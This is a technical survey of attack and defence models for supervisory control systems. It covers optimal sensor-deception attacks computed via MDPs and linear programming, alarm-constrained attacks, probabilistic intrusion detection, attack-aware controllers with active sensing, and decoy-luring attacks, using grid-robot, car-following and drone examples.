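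Linear programming is also slower in practice than its theoretical guarantee suggests. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), it is often slower than other methods on systems with more than a few thousand states. The main alternative is value iteration, the repeated updating from 0 shown earlier for the corridor. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that value iteration can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case but often outperforms general-purpose linear programming software on common test problems.

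Value iteration can underestimate the risk of an attack if it stops too early. In the grid with R1, the estimates for cell 1 rise from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8, so stopping there would give 0.875 for an attack that succeeds with probability 1. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, popular verification programs computed only such lower bounds until about a decade ago and had no reliable rule for when to stop. Newer versions of the method also compute an upper bound, so an engineer can see how far the estimate might be from the true value.

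The 2019 paper's only example is the grid robot. It does not test the method on a large system or report running times. For the later version with costs, Meira-Góes and colleagues used PRISM, an existing program for analysing probabilistic models.

### Two safe supervisors with different exposure

R2 is the paper's other safe supervisor for the grid robot. When the attacker has compromised "east", the linear programme gives a value of 1/2 for R2 instead of 1.

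The attack on R1 causes an unsafe state with probability 1 because state A permits both moves, and whenever the robot goes north first, the supervisor returns to A and the attacker gets another chance.

R2 has five states and six transitions, two for "east", two for "north" and one each for "west" and "south". In one arrangement of these transitions that gives the reported value, the robot's first move determines all the later ones. In the starting state, D, the supervisor permits moves east and north. After a report of "east", it lets the robot move only between cells 1 and 2, and after a report of "north", only between cells 1 and 3.

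In this arrangement, D is the only state that permits both moves, and the supervisor never returns to it. If the robot first moves east, the attacker erases the report and the robot's next move is into the obstacle. If it first moves north, the supervisor will never again permit a move east. The attacker cannot forge a report of "east" either, because the supervisor has disabled that event. The value is therefore

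$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12.$$

The result is the same if the six transitions instead let the robot choose east or north for its first trip and then make it alternate between the two. The supervisor still permits both moves only once.

An ordinary safety check assumes that reports are true, so it cannot distinguish the two supervisors. Designers usually aim to restrict the plant as little as possible, so they would favour R1, which permits every move that keeps the robot out of cell 4. R2 halves the best attack's chance of success, but in either arrangement the robot loses most of its freedom after the first move.

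Restricting the robot does not always make it harder to attack. For example, a supervisor could make the robot complete one trip east and one trip north before behaving like R1. This supervisor permits less than R1 does, but the attacker can let every report through until both trips are over, then start erasing "east", and still succeed with probability 1.

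## What changes when tampering is costly or can be detected?

An attacker who has compromised both "east" and "west" can succeed against the grid robot's supervisor R1 with probability 1, either by erasing "east" or by passing it on and then forging "west". If erasing a report costs the attacker 5 units and forging one costs 1, the second attack achieves the same probability of success at a fifth of the cost.

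*Synthesis of Optimal Multiobjective Attack Strategies for Controlled Systems*, the 2022 paper by Meira-Góes, Kwong and Lafortune, deals with costs in two steps. The first finds the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state, as before with the arena and the winning level. The second picks, from the attacks that attain this probability, the one that minimises a cost function. The paper treats this second step as a stochastic shortest path problem.

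In such a problem, the decision-maker in an MDP pays a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s and wants to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. The cost C is 0 at the goal, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$C(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, C(s') \Big].$$

In the grid example, the attacker incurs a cost only once, after a move east, so the expected cost is 1 if it forges "west" and 5 if it erases "east".

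Loops also give the cost equations more than one solution. An attacker who passes on every true report incurs no cost, and the robot returns to its starting cell, so a cost of 0 satisfies the equations. That solution describes an attacker who waits forever and never succeeds. The correct solution here is the largest one, which is 1, whereas for reachability probabilities it was the least. A modeller can avoid the problem by assigning a small positive cost to every move, which makes the total cost of waiting forever infinite.

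Some attacks are not certain to succeed, such as the one on R2, which fails in half of the runs. The modeller then has to decide when to stop counting costs. If counting stops once success has become impossible, the attacker incurs the cost of an erasure only when the robot's first move is east, so the expected cost is half that of one erasure.

### The price of the last percentage point

The two-step rule first finds the attacks with the highest probability of success and compares costs only among those, so it can select a much more costly attack for a slightly higher probability. Suppose one attack succeeds with probability 1.00 at a cost of 100, and another succeeds with probability 0.99 at a cost of 1. The rule selects the first, which costs 99 units more and raises the probability of success by one percentage point. That choice makes sense only if the attacker values a success at more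 than 9,900 units.

A defender can therefore treat the probability as a worst case, but not the cost. The cost is that of the most successful attack, and a less successful but still harmful attack could cost far less. An engineer who learns that the optimal attack costs 100 might dismiss an intruder with a budget of 10, even though the attack that works 99 times in 100 is within that budget.

A small change in probability can also change which attack is selected. If better measurements of the plant lowered the higher-cost attack's probability from 1.00 to 0.989, the rule would select the lower-cost attack instead, and the reported cost would fall from 100 to 1. The probabilities in a plant model are usually estimates, so an engineer should check how the cost responds to small changes in them.

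Designers of ordinary controllers face the same choice. The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes work by Ding and colleagues that minimises an expected cost while maximising the probability of completing a task, and work by Guo and Zavlanos that only requires this probability to exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the better of the two attacks above is the one with the lower expected cost. With a threshold of 0.995, an attacker who may randomise can choose each attack with probability 0.5, at an expected cost of 50.5. Computing the lowest cost for a range of thresholds would show the defender how quickly the cost rises as the threshold approaches the maximum probability, which a single optimal attack does not show. A modeller could also fix the attacker's budget in advance.

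### A limit on the chance of an alarm

Detection can restrain an attacker more than cost does. The stealthy attacks in the 2020 model never set off an alarm, which is a strict condition, because a real attacker might accept some risk. Sasahara, Tanaka and Sandberg (2022), in *Attack Impact Evaluation by Exact Convexification through State Space Augmentation*, let the attacker run a limited risk over the whole attack. Their model is an MDP with a deadline T. Some of its states form an alarm region, and the attacker collects a reward $r_t$ at each step, which measures the damage. The attacker solves

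$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(X_t \text{ is in the alarm region for some } t \le T\big) \le \Delta,$$

where $X_t$ is the state at time t and Δ is the largest acceptable probability of an alarm. With Δ = 0, the attacker must avoid every alarm, as in the 2020 model.

The attacker's moves in this model are general actions, and in the paper's example they are signals to the actuators. The method also applies to sensor attacks, because their arena is also an MDP in which only the attacker makes choices. One can add a deadline and an alarm region to it and impose the same limit. As in the other models, the attacker knows the whole system and sees its current state.

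The state includes the detector's state, so the method can handle detectors with memory. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector, for example, keeps a running total. At each step it adds the difference between the measured and expected values, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to 0 if it would be negative. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. With an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 3, an attack that shifts every measurement by 2 increases the total by 1 per step and triggers the alarm at the fourth step. A detector that checks each difference separately against a threshold above 2 would never detect this attack.

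### Why the best attack depends on history

The attacker needed neither memory nor randomness without the alarm limit, but Sasahara and colleagues give a small example in which it needs both when the limit applies. At the first step, an alarm goes off with probability 1/4, whatever the attacker does. Every run then passes through the same state, where the attacker makes its only choice. A safe action yields a reward of 1. A risky action yields 10 with probability 1/2, and otherwise yields nothing and sets off an alarm. The alarm limit Δ is 1/2.

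Let α be the probability that the attacker takes the risky action when there has been no alarm, and β the probability that it does so after an alarm. The probability of at least one alarm must satisfy

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{\alpha}{2} \le \tfrac12,$$

so α can be at most 2/3. There is no limit on β, because a run that already contains an alarm counts against Δ whether or not a second one follows. The expected reward is 1 + 3α + β. The best attack has α = 2/3 and β = 1, with an expected reward of 4. An attacker who ignores the past has to use one probability in both cases. That probability can't exceed 2/3 either, and the expected reward is then only 11/3.

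The best attack also has to be randomized. If the attacker always took the risky action when there had been no alarm, the probability of an alarm would be 5/8, which exceeds the limit. If it never did, the expected reward would fall to 2.

An attacker who may use the entire history has an enormous number of possible strategies. Sasahara and colleagues prove that the attacker can achieve the same maximum expected reward using only the current time, the state and whether an alarm has gone off. They replace each state x by two states, (x, 0) and (x, 1), where the second number is a flag that changes from 0 to 1 at the first alarm and never changes back. The flag is therefore 1 at the deadline exactly when an alarm has occurred during the run, so the limit on the whole run becomes a limit on the final step.

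Linear programming then finds the attack, although with different variables from those in the 2019 paper. The earlier programme had a value for each vertex. This one has a variable $\rho_t(x, y, a)$ for the probability that, at time t, the system is in state x with flag y and the attacker takes action a. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these variables, and the alarm limit is

$$\sum_x \rho_T(x, 1) \le \Delta.$$

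The remaining constraints make the probability of being in each state equal to the total probability of arriving there from the previous step. To recover the attack, one divides $\rho_t(x, y, a)$ by its sum over all actions, with the time, state and flag held fixed. The result is the probability with which the attacker should choose $a$.

The paper simulates a system with 16 positions, which an attacker tries to push away from position 1. The attacker has three actions, and "up" usually moves the system one position higher. The run has 16 time points, and the damage at each equals the number of the current position. Positions 6 to 16 set off the alarm. By the paper's formulas, strategies that use the full history have about 8 × 10²⁶ dimensions, while those that use the flag have 1,536.

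With Δ = 0.5, the best attack causes an expected total damage of 84.99, which corresponds to an average position of about 5.3. Some runs never enter the alarm region, but those that do typically contain more than ten alarms, because the attacker has no reason to hold back after the first one.

Sasahara and colleagues regard this as unrealistic. Operators may ignore a single alarm, because false alarms happen, but they are likely to respond to a series of them. The paper therefore replaces the flag with a counter and limits the probability of at least i alarms to $0.5^i$, for every i. The best attack then stays near the edge of the alarm region even after an alarm, and the expected damage falls to 58.16. Both calculations use the same plant and detector, so the estimate of the worst damage drops by about a third only because the modeller changed the assumption about the attacker's tolerance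 for alarms.

An alarm does not stop the attack in either version. If the first alarm shut the plant down, the shutdown state would record that an alarm had occurred, so the flag would be unnecessary.

### Reports that are plausible but too frequent

A stealthy attack evades logical detectors, which check only whether a sequence of reports could occur in normal operation. The attack may still change how often some sequences occur, and a detector can look for this change by comparing observed frequencies with normal ones.

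In an example from Fahim and colleagues, an autonomous car follows a human-driven car, starting at distance 2. The attacker waits until the distance is 1, where the supervisor keeps the gap from closing, and immediately forges a report that the gap has widened. The supervisor's state now corresponds to distance 2, so it permits the gap to close. If the gap actually widens next, the attacker erases that report, because the supervisor has already received one. The cars then behave as if they had no supervisor, and the probability of a collision rises from 0 to 1/3.

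A logical detector can't recognise this attack because gaps often widen in normal operation. But after the cars reach distance 1, the next report is always "wider" under the attack, compared with a probability of only 1/9 in normal operation.

To measure this difference, Fahim and colleagues compare two probabilities. Let s be the events that have really occurred and r the reports that the attacker has turned them into. The detection level of s is

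$$\text{det}(s) = \frac{P_{\text{attack}}(s)}{P_{\text{attack}}(s) + P_{\text{normal}}(r)},$$

where $P_{\text{attack}}(s)$ is the probability that s occurs under the attack and $P_{\text{normal}}(r)$ is the probability that r occurs without an attacker. If r is impossible in normal operation, the level is 1, and a logical detector would also notice. A level of 1/2 means that the two explanations are equally likely to produce the evidence.

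Suppose the gap closes from 2 to 1 and the attacker forges "wider". The gap closes with probability 0.1 and the attacker then always forges the report, so the attack produces these reports with probability 0.1. Normal operation produces them with probability 0.1 × 1/9, or about 0.011. The detection level is 0.1 / 0.111 = 0.9. If the cars first stay at distance 2 for a step, both probabilities are multiplied by 0.8, so the level is still 0.9.

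Meira-Góes, Keroglou and Lafortune obtained the same numbers from an earlier version of the example in *Towards probabilistic intrusion detection in supervisory control of discrete event systems* (2020). Both papers describe the reports as 90% more likely under the attack, but they are nine times as likely.

A level of 0.9 means that an attack is under way with probability 0.9 only if attacks were as common as normal operation to begin with. If the attacker is active in one run out of 1,000, the odds of an attack after these reports are 9 to 999, so its probability is still below 1%. An operator therefore needs to know how common attacks are before deciding how to respond to such a report.

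### From one attack to all of them

A detector has to decide while the supervisor can still prevent the damage. Fahim and colleagues therefore apply the measure to detection strings, the shortest sequences of real events after which a single controllable event could take the plant into the critical state. In the attack on the cars, these sequences end when the cars first reach distance 1. Once the forged report arrives, the detector must decide whether to keep the gap from closing. In this respect the task is harder than diagnosing a machine fault, where some definitions let the detector collect evidence until it is almost certain.

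The 2020 detection paper by Meira-Góes and colleagues chooses a threshold ε above 1/2 and calls a system ε-safe against a given attack if every detection string whose reports could occur in normal operation has a level of at least ε. The given attack is one that maximises the probability of reaching the critical state. The cars are 0.9-safe against the attack above.

That guarantee says nothing about other attacks. An attacker could, for example, pass on all true reports the first time the cars reach distance 1 and forge "wider" only the second time. To cover this attack, one would have to repeat the analysis. Fahim and colleagues instead take the lowest level over all attacks. A system is λ-sensor-attack detectable if

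$$\inf_{A}\; \inf_{s}\; \text{det}(s) \ge \lambda, \qquad \tfrac12 < \lambda \le 1,$$

where A ranges over the complete and consistent attacks that can reach the critical state, and s over the detection strings of A. The symbol inf stands for the greatest lower bound. The delayed attack on the cars also has a level of 0.9, because everything before the forgery is equally likely with and without the attacker. The same holds for every other attack in this class, so the cars are 0.9-sensor-attack detectable.

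There are infinitely many attacks and strings, so the authors turn the question into a search for the shortest path through a graph. The construction has three parts:

1. One automaton describes the plant and supervisor in normal operation. Another contains every move that an attacker could make. A forged event leaves the plant where it is and has probability 1, and an erased event keeps the probability of the real event.
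2. A further graph, the verifier, runs the two automata side by side on matching reports. Each edge has a weight, the logarithm of the probability of the step under attack divided by the probability of the corresponding report in normal operation.
3. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method that allows negative weights, finds the path with the smallest total weight from the start to a state that is one controllable event away from disaster.

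Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, so a path of total weight $w$ has an overall ratio of $e^w$, and the shortest path gives the lowest detection level, $e^w/(1+e^w)$. For the cars, the gap closes with the same probability in both automata, so that step has weight log 1 = 0. The forgery has probability 1 under attack and 1/9 normally, so its weight is log 9. The shortest path therefore has weight log 9, and the lowest detection level is 9/10.

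If the graph contains a loop with negative total weight, an attacker can repeat the loop until the evidence of an attack has disappeared. For example, suppose a real event has probability 0.5 under attack, while the matching report has probability 0.8 in normal operation. Each round multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.625, so five rounds reduce odds of 9 to 1 to slightly less than even. The system is then not λ-sensor-attack detectable for any λ above 1/2.

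The test result depends on the worst string, however rare. In the example, the plant completes five rounds of the loop with a probability of only about 0.03, and an attacker can't make it do so more often. A system could therefore fail the test even if a detector recognises nearly all successful attacks.

For a plant with n states and a supervisor with m, the newer test's running time grows at most as $(nm)^4$. The 2020 test for a single attack had to check paths and loops one by one and could take exponentially long. The newer test also finds the largest λ that a system achieves, since this is the lowest detection level, provided that level exceeds 1/2.

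### Where frequencies help and where they fail

If the attacker forges a single report that has probability q in normal operation, and everything else is equally likely with and without the attacker, the level is 1/(1 + q). Forging is therefore risky when the report is rare and safe when the detector expects it anyway.

The grid robot under R1 fails the test for every permitted λ against two attacks, both of which eventually succeed with probability 1. In normal operation, the next report after "east" is always "west". An attacker who forges "west" then produces exactly the expected sequence, and the detection level is 1/2. Erasing "east" is even harder to detect. The erased move has probability 1/2, and receiving no report is compatible with every normal run, so the formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3. The model has no clock, so a detector can't flag an overdue report.

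Even when a system passes, the guarantee compares normal operation with only one attack at a time. A detector that looks only for the immediate forgery on the cars has to raise an alarm when "wider" directly follows their first approach. This happens in one normal run out of 18, because the cars reach distance 1 in half of the runs and the gap then widens at once with probability 1/9. But another attacker might wait one, two or even ten steps at distance 1 before forging the report. The level is 0.9 against each of these attacks. To catch them all, the detector must raise an alarm at every widening from distance 1, which occurs in half of all normal runs. The value of λ alone doesn't measure this difference in false alarms.

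The test also covers only deterministic attacks, in which the same history always leads to the same false reports. Suppose the attacker instead forges "wider" with probability 1/9 each time the cars arrive at distance 1, and otherwise passes on true reports until the next arrival. Counting both forged and genuine reports, the probability that "wider" comes directly after an arrival rises from 1/9 to 17/81, or about 0.21. The same comparison gives a level of about 0.65 for these reports, well below 0.9. However, the attack is less likely to succeed, as the probability of a collision falls from 1/3 to 1/19.

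To apply the test, the defender must know the supervisor, the plant with all its probabilities, and which events the attacker has compromised. For ε-safety, the defender must also know the attack. Errors in the probabilities affect the result. For example, if the gap between the cars normally widened from distance 1 half the time instead of one time in nine, the level for the immediate forgery would be 2/3, and the detector that checks only for this forgery would raise false alarms in a quarter of normal runs.

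## What if the controller expects to be attacked?

The grid robot's supervisor R2 halves the best attack's chance of success compared with R1, but it wasn't optimised against attackers. An engineer who wants a better supervisor can't compute the best attack on every candidate, because there are infinitely many. Redesigning a supervisor to defeat one computed attack isn't enough, because the attacker can switch to another. The alternative is a model in which the controller and the attacker both make choices.

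In such a model, the best probability of reaching its goal that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max_{C}\,\min_{A}\;\Pr(\text{the system reaches the goal} \mid C, A),$$

where C ranges over the defender's strategies and A over the attacks. Fixing the defender's strategy turns the game back into a decision process with the attacker as its only player, like the arena for R1. "The best attack" therefore has no meaning until the controller is known, and the value of a controller depends on the attack that is worst for it.

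A controller that doesn't know its sensors are under attack can perform badly. In *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing and Reactive Sensor Attacks*, Kulkarni, Han and colleagues (2021) studied a robot that mistakes blocked sensors for random failures, and computed the states from which an attacker can exploit the mistake. The same group then gave the robot a model of the attacker.

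### Choosing which sensors to query

*Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies Under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) models a defender that tries to reach a goal in an MDP without seeing the state directly. Each sensor covers some of the states and reports only whether the system is in one of them. In the paper's motivating example, a drone must reach a flag before its battery runs out. A randomly moving cloud can delay the drone, which relies on a network of sensors to locate the cloud.

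Each round has four steps:

1. The defender chooses a control action and a set of sensors to query.
2. The system moves at random to a new state.
3. The attacker, who sees the new state and the defender's choices, blocks some of the sensors.
4. The defender receives the readings of the queried sensors that the attacker has not blocked.

This attacker can jam sensors but cannot forge readings, and the defender knows which sensors are blocked. The attackers in the earlier models were more powerful because they could forge reports and the supervisor could not tell an erased report from an event that never happened.

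The defender keeps track of its belief, the set B of states the system may be in. After action a, query σ and blocking choice β, the new belief is

$$B' = \text{Post}(B, a) \cap \text{Obs}(s', \sigma, \beta).$$

Post(B, a) contains every state that action a could lead to from some state in B. Obs(s′, σ, β) contains every state that fits the readings received in the new state s′. A state of the game is a pair (s, B), where s is the true state and B is the belief. The attacker cannot change the true state directly, but it can keep the belief larger than it would otherwise be.

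Blocking only removes information, so the true state is always in B. A forged reading could exclude the true state from B, so the method doesn't carry over directly to attackers who forge readings.

### A strategy that reaches the goal with probability 1

Udupa and colleagues look for strategies that reach the goal with probability 1 against every attack in the model. Their algorithm repeatedly shrinks a set Y of candidate states:

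1. Start with all states of the game except those from which the attacker could win with positive probability even if the defender saw everything.
2. For each belief, find the allowed actions. An action here is a control action together with a query, and it is allowed if it keeps the game inside Y from every state that shares the belief.
3. Work backwards from the goal and collect the states from which the defender can make progress. A defender's state qualifies if some allowed action leads to collected states, and an attacker's state if every blocking choice does. A chance state qualifies if at least one outcome is a collected state and no outcome lies outside Y.
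4. Replace Y with the collected set and return to step 2, until Y stops changing.

The defender can succeed with probability 1 from exactly the states that remain. It does so by choosing at random among the actions allowed for its current belief, giving each a positive probability.

Randomising helps because the defender may not know which allowed action makes progress. Suppose a robot cannot tell which of two rooms it is in. One has an exit to the west and the other an exit to the east, and walking into a wall does no harm. If the robot always walks west, it may stay in the second room forever. If it tosses a fair coin to choose each move, it gets out in two moves on average from either room. It could also alternate between west and east, but it would have to remember its last move as well as its belief.

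The proof that the strategy succeeds uses the same idea. From every remaining state, the defender has at least a fixed positive chance γ of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps, whatever the attacker does. If the defender fails, it is still in one of the remaining states and can try again. The probability of failing k times in a row is therefore at most (1 − γ)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. With γ = 0.1, for example, this bound is about 0.5% after 50 attempts.

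The algorithm uses only which moves are possible, not their probabilities, so its guarantee holds even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, as long as the list of possible moves is right. But the guarantee includes no deadline. If the robot in the two rooms chose the useful direction with probability 0.01, it would still get out eventually, but would need 100 moves on average.

### What one blocked sensor can do

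The paper's example has five sensors and a defender who starts in state s6 and wants to reach s4. The only control action in s6 leads at random to s0, s1, s2 or s7, and the right next action depends on which of these the defender reaches. Action a0 leads from s1 to the goal, but from s7 it leads to a state with no way out, and it is also a losing choice from s2. The defender therefore has to distinguish s1 from both s2 and s7.

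Sensor A covers s0 and s1, B covers s1 and s2, C covers s0, s2 and s3, and E covers s2, s6 and s7. No available query includes the fifth sensor, D. The table shows which queries from s6 belong to a strategy that succeeds with probability 1.

| Query | No attack | Attacker can block B or E | Attacker can block any one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | yes | no: blocking A can leave s1 or s2 |
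| A and C | yes | yes | no: blocking A can leave s1 or s7 |
| B only | no | no | no |
| B and E | yes | no: blocking E can leave s1 or s2 | no |

With no attack, querying B alone fails because its reading is the same in s1 and s2. (The paper gives the uncertain pair as s1 and s7, which doesn't match the sensor's coverage, but the conclusion is the same.)

An attacker limited to B and E forces the defender to stop using one query, but the defender can still succeed with probability 1 from all the same starting states. If the attacker can block any one sensor, the defender can no longer do this from s6. Choosing the query at random doesn't help, because the attacker sees the query before deciding what to block. Computing the three cases took 4.3, 6.5 and 14.1 seconds on a laptop.

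### Sensors that the attacker doesn't know about

The defender may do better if it has a sensor the attacker doesn't know about. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) studies when to use such a sensor. A hypergame is a game in which the players have different ideas of the game they are playing. Here the attacker's version lacks the hidden sensor, and the defender knows this. Querying the sensor for the first time reveals it, and τ steps later the attacker can block it too.

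The method solves the game backwards, first finding the states from which the defender wins with probability 1 once the sensor is revealed and the delay is running. These states become goals in the game before the revelation, where the attacker makes only choices that are rational in its own version of the game. For a defender who wants to win with probability 1, surprising the attacker without using the hidden sensor provably brings no benefit.

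In the paper's small example, the defender moves at random from s1 to s2 or s3. It must then take action b in s2 or action a in s3, because the wrong action leads to a dead end. Only the hidden sensor distinguishes the two states. With a delay of one step, the defender queries this sensor during the move from s1, learns the state before the attacker can react, and reaches the goal with probability 1.

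Two larger case studies count the starting positions from which the defender can guarantee success. One uses a 25-node network in which one of the five sensors is hidden, and the other uses a six-by-six grid, based on the game Mario Bros., in which two of the four sensors are hidden.

| Hidden sensors and delay | Network | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| none hidden | 9 | 6 |
| hidden, delay 0 | 9 | 6 |
| hidden, delay 1 | 12 | 8 |
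| hidden, delay 2 | 12 | 12 |
| hidden, delay 3 | 15 | 14 |

The delay matters when Mario moves from cell 21 of the grid. He may need a hidden sensor to find out whether he has reached cell 15, and then need it again on the next move. With a delay of 1, the attacker can block the second query, so Mario has no guarantee, but with a delay of 2 he can use the sensor both times.

Hiding sensors does not help in either case study when there is no delay. The defender must also know the delay, and the attacker must not suspect that a hidden sensor exists. If the attacker reacts faster than the defender expects, the extra starting positions may no longer be safe.

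### Supervisors that withstand every false report

An attacker who forges reports calls for a different design. In *Synthesis of Supervisors Robust Against Sensor Deception Attacks*, Meira-Góes, Lafortune and Marchand (2021) return to attackers who erase and forge reports of compromised events, using a model without probabilities. They look for a supervisor that keeps the plant from ever reaching a critical state, whatever the attacker does. If the designer knows nothing about the attacker's strategy, they assume an "all-out" attacker, who may make any permitted change at any time, so a supervisor that withstands this attacker also withstands all the others.

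The method builds a graph similar to the insertion-deletion attack structure, but with the supervisor's choices left open. It deletes every node at which the plant may be in a critical state. It then removes the supervisor's choices that could lead to a deleted node, taking into account that the supervisor must make the same choice after identical reports. The remaining graph contains every robust supervisor, so if nothing remains, no robust supervisor exists.

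For the grid robot with "east" compromised, a robust supervisor can't permit "east" and "north" together, because the robot might move east unreported and then north into the obstacle. Instead, the supervisor can permit just "east" and "west" until it receives a report of "west". The attacker can't forge that report, so the robot must be back in its starting cell, and the supervisor can then send it north. This strategy reduces the attacker's chance of success to 0. If the attacker has compromised all four events, the supervisor can still keep the robot safe by permitting just "east" and "west" for the whole run, but the robot then never visits the northern cell.

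A supervisor can also keep the plant safe by bringing it to a halt. In the paper's example, the supervisor can initially permit event a or event b, but not both. The plant can continue indefinitely if the supervisor permits b, but soon gets stuck if it permits a. Both choices lead to robust supervisors, and the paper's basic procedure for extracting one may select either. The paper suggests adding a reward that penalises getting stuck. The defender in the 2022 game cannot satisfy its guarantee by stopping, because it has to reach a goal.

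### When the attacker knows the policy

*Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2019) models an attacker that alters the commands to the machine but not the sensor readings, and both players see the true state. The controller commits to a policy first, and the attacker can study it for as long as it likes before choosing a response. This is called a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. The two act simultaneously at each step, so the attacker knows the probabilities of the controller's actions but not which one it will take.

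Randomising therefore helps for a different reason than in the 2022 model. It keeps the attacker from predicting the next action. Suppose a controller can send the command "move" over either of two radio channels, and the attacker can jam one channel per step. If the controller always uses the same channel, the attacker jams it and the robot never moves. If the controller chooses a channel at random, each command gets through with probability 1/2, so the robot eventually moves with probability 1. An attacker who could see the choice of channel before jamming could block every command.

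Niu and Clark make this point with an example in which the controller and the attacker each choose "move" or "stay" for a robot. In the printed version, the robot stays when both choose "stay", so an attacker who always chose "stay" would win against any policy. Their conclusion is correct if the robot instead moves whenever the two choices match.

The guarantee is a number between 0 and 1, the highest probability of completing the task that the controller can secure against the worst attack. Niu and Clark consider only policies that depend on the current state of the game, which includes progress on the task. The value of a state s satisfies

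$$v(s) = \max_{\mu}\min_{\tau} \sum_{u,w,s'} \mu(u)\,\tau(w)\,P(s' \mid s,u,w)\,v(s'),$$

where μ and τ are the probabilities with which the controller and attacker choose their actions u and w in s. Their algorithm solves this equation by value iteration.

In a simulation, a drone must deliver packages to three places in a fixed order and return home, avoiding obstacles, while an attacker distorts its commands. From eight starting points, the policy that accounts for the attacker completes the task with probabilities between 0.49 and 0.90, compared with 0.17 to 0.61 for a policy designed without an attacker in mind. Accounting for the attacker raises the average probability from about 0.37 to 0.65.

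When the attacker can always force a collision, Niu and Clark instead minimise the average collision penalty per completed patrol. With a penalty of 20 per collision, their policy averages 23.90, compared with 40.52 for a policy that ignores the attacker. The drone uses more control effort to stay away from the obstacles.

### The price of a guarantee

The problem takes the least computation when the defender can see the state. Niu and Clark's delivery map has 400 states, and combining it with the drone's progress on the task gives 2,000. Estimating the transition probabilities took 890 seconds, and computing the policy then took 45. They describe their algorithm as running in polynomial time.

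A defender with incomplete information has to consider beliefs, which are sets of states the system might be in. A system with 8 states has 255 possible beliefs, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Udupa and colleagues show that the problem they studied in 2022 is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. With hidden sensors, the model also needs a clock to track the delay. In the Mario example, the total computing time rose from 421 seconds with no delay to 1,192 seconds with a delay of 3.

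Synthesizing a robust supervisor can take time doubly exponential in the number of plant states, because the graph can grow exponentially with the plant and pruning it can take time exponential in the size of the graph. This worst-case bound is still one exponential lower than for the method in *Supervisor Synthesis to Thwart Cyber Attack with Bounded Sensor Reading Alterations*. Actual graphs can be much smaller. For the paper's four-state plant, the upper bound is 144 nodes, but the graph has only 26.

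These guarantees also make the designs conservative. When the attacker can block any sensor, the 2022 algorithm returns no strategy from s6, even though a guess between s1 and s7 would sometimes be right. It treats a starting state with a 99% chance of success the same as one with a 1% chance.

In *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019), Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues aim for the highest probability of success instead of certainty. To keep the search manageable, they give both the defender and the attacker finite-state controllers of fixed sizes. The defender then doesn't need to track every possible belief, but either side might do better with more memory.

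## How is an attack towards a chosen decoy state computed?

An attacker who knows a robot's controller can try to lure the robot to a particular place as well as disrupt its work. In the 2025 model of Rahmani and colleagues, the robot moves through a POMDP under a finite-state controller, which the attacker knows but cannot change. The attacker falsifies the sensor readings to maximize the probability that the robot enters a decoy state. In *Optimal Sensor Deception to Deviate from an Allowed Itinerary*, Rahmani, Ahadi and Fu (2023) studied the reverse case, in which the moving agent falsifies the readings of the system that monitors it.

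### A fixed table of false readings

The attacker chooses an observation alteration, a function α from the set Ω of possible readings to itself. Whenever the robot should receive the reading o, it receives α(o) instead. The attacker fixes α before the run, as the defenders do when they repaint the beacons before the intruder arrives.

A table can swap two readings or give several places the same reading. It can also replace a sensor's reading with the blank one, which has the same effect as switching the sensor off. The table is applied to each reading only once, so if α turns red into green and green into blue, a robot at a red beacon receives green, not blue.

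Each replacement has a cost c(o, o′), and leaving a reading unchanged normally costs nothing. The attacker pays once for each entry in the table, however often the reading occurs during the run. With a budget B and a set $S_D$ of decoy states, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \Pr_{\alpha}(\text{the robot ever enters } S_D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{o \in \Omega} c(o, \alpha(o)) \le B.$$

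The table must apply the same rule at every place that produces the same reading. Suppose a robot passes one of two doorways, the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, and both have a green beacon. The controller goes east on green and north on red. The decoy lies east of the first doorway and north of the second. The robot reaches the decoy with probability 0.7 if the attacker leaves green unchanged, and with probability 0.3 if the attacker changes green to red. If the attacker could choose separately at each doorway, the robot would always reach the decoy.

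The equation that takes the best action in each state therefore doesn't apply here. It would give "leave green alone" at one doorway and "turn green into red" at the other, and a single table can't do both.

### The Markov chain for one table

Once the table is fixed, the pairs (s, n) of a POMDP state and a memory node again form a Markov chain. The only change is that the controller uses the altered reading α(O(s)). Its action is therefore a = γ(n, α(O(s))), and its next node is n′ = δ(n, α(O(s))).

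Let z(s, n) be the probability of ever reaching the decoy from (s, n). It is 1 if s is a decoy state and 0 if no path leads from (s, n) to the decoy. Otherwise,

$$z(s,n) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\; z(s', n').$$

The five-by-five grid has 25 cells and its controller has three nodes, so testing one table means solving at most 75 linear equations.

The difficulty is that $k$ readings give $k^k$ possible tables. The grid robot has eight readings, one for each of its seven sensors and a blank one. Even if the attacker cannot change the starting cell's reading, $8^7$ tables remain, or about two million.

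### Why the best table is hard to find

Rahmani and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this difficulty in general unless the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP is false. They show that it is NP-complete to decide whether some table within the budget leads the system to the decoy with probability at least r. A proposed table is easy to check by adding up its costs and solving the chain's equations, but a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

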